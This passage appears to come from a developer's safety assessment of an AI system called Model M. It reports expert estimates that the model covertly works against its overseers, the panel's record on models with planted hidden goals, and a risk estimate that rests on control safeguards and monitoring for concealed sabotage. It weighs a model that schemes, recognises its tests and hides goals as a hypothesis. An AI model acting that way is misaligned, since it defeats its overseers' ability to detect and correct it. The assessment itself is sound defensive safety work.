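> On 3 March, before discussing the evidence, five experts separately estimated the probability that Model M would covertly work against us if it judged that nobody would find out. Their answers were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%. Three of the five work for us, and all five saw the same test results. The expert who answered 30% believes that the model recognises most of our tests, while the others think that a scheming model of this ability would have made mistakes we could detect. We have not resolved this disagreement. The same panel has judged 60 models, half of which had planted goals. It gave a median probability below 5% to 22 of them, and 3 of those 22 had a planted goal. None of the 60 was as capable as Model M, and we do not know how well the panel judges goals that a model conceals for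 its own reasons. We do not use the panel's probabilities to lower our risk estimate, which assumes that Model M has a harmful goal. The estimate relies on the limits of the model's abilities and on our safeguards, which we estimate a hostile model would have a 0.75% chance of defeating before we caught it. Our limit is 1%. The estimate would be too low if Model M can attack more skilfully than our red team. The panel's objections led us to add two tests and remove one of the model's permissions. Each expert has also forecast whether monitoring will find a confirmed case of concealed sabotage in the first 90 days of use, and we will publish the forecasts and their scores on 1 July. If we find such a case, or if we retrain the model, this assessment no longer applies.
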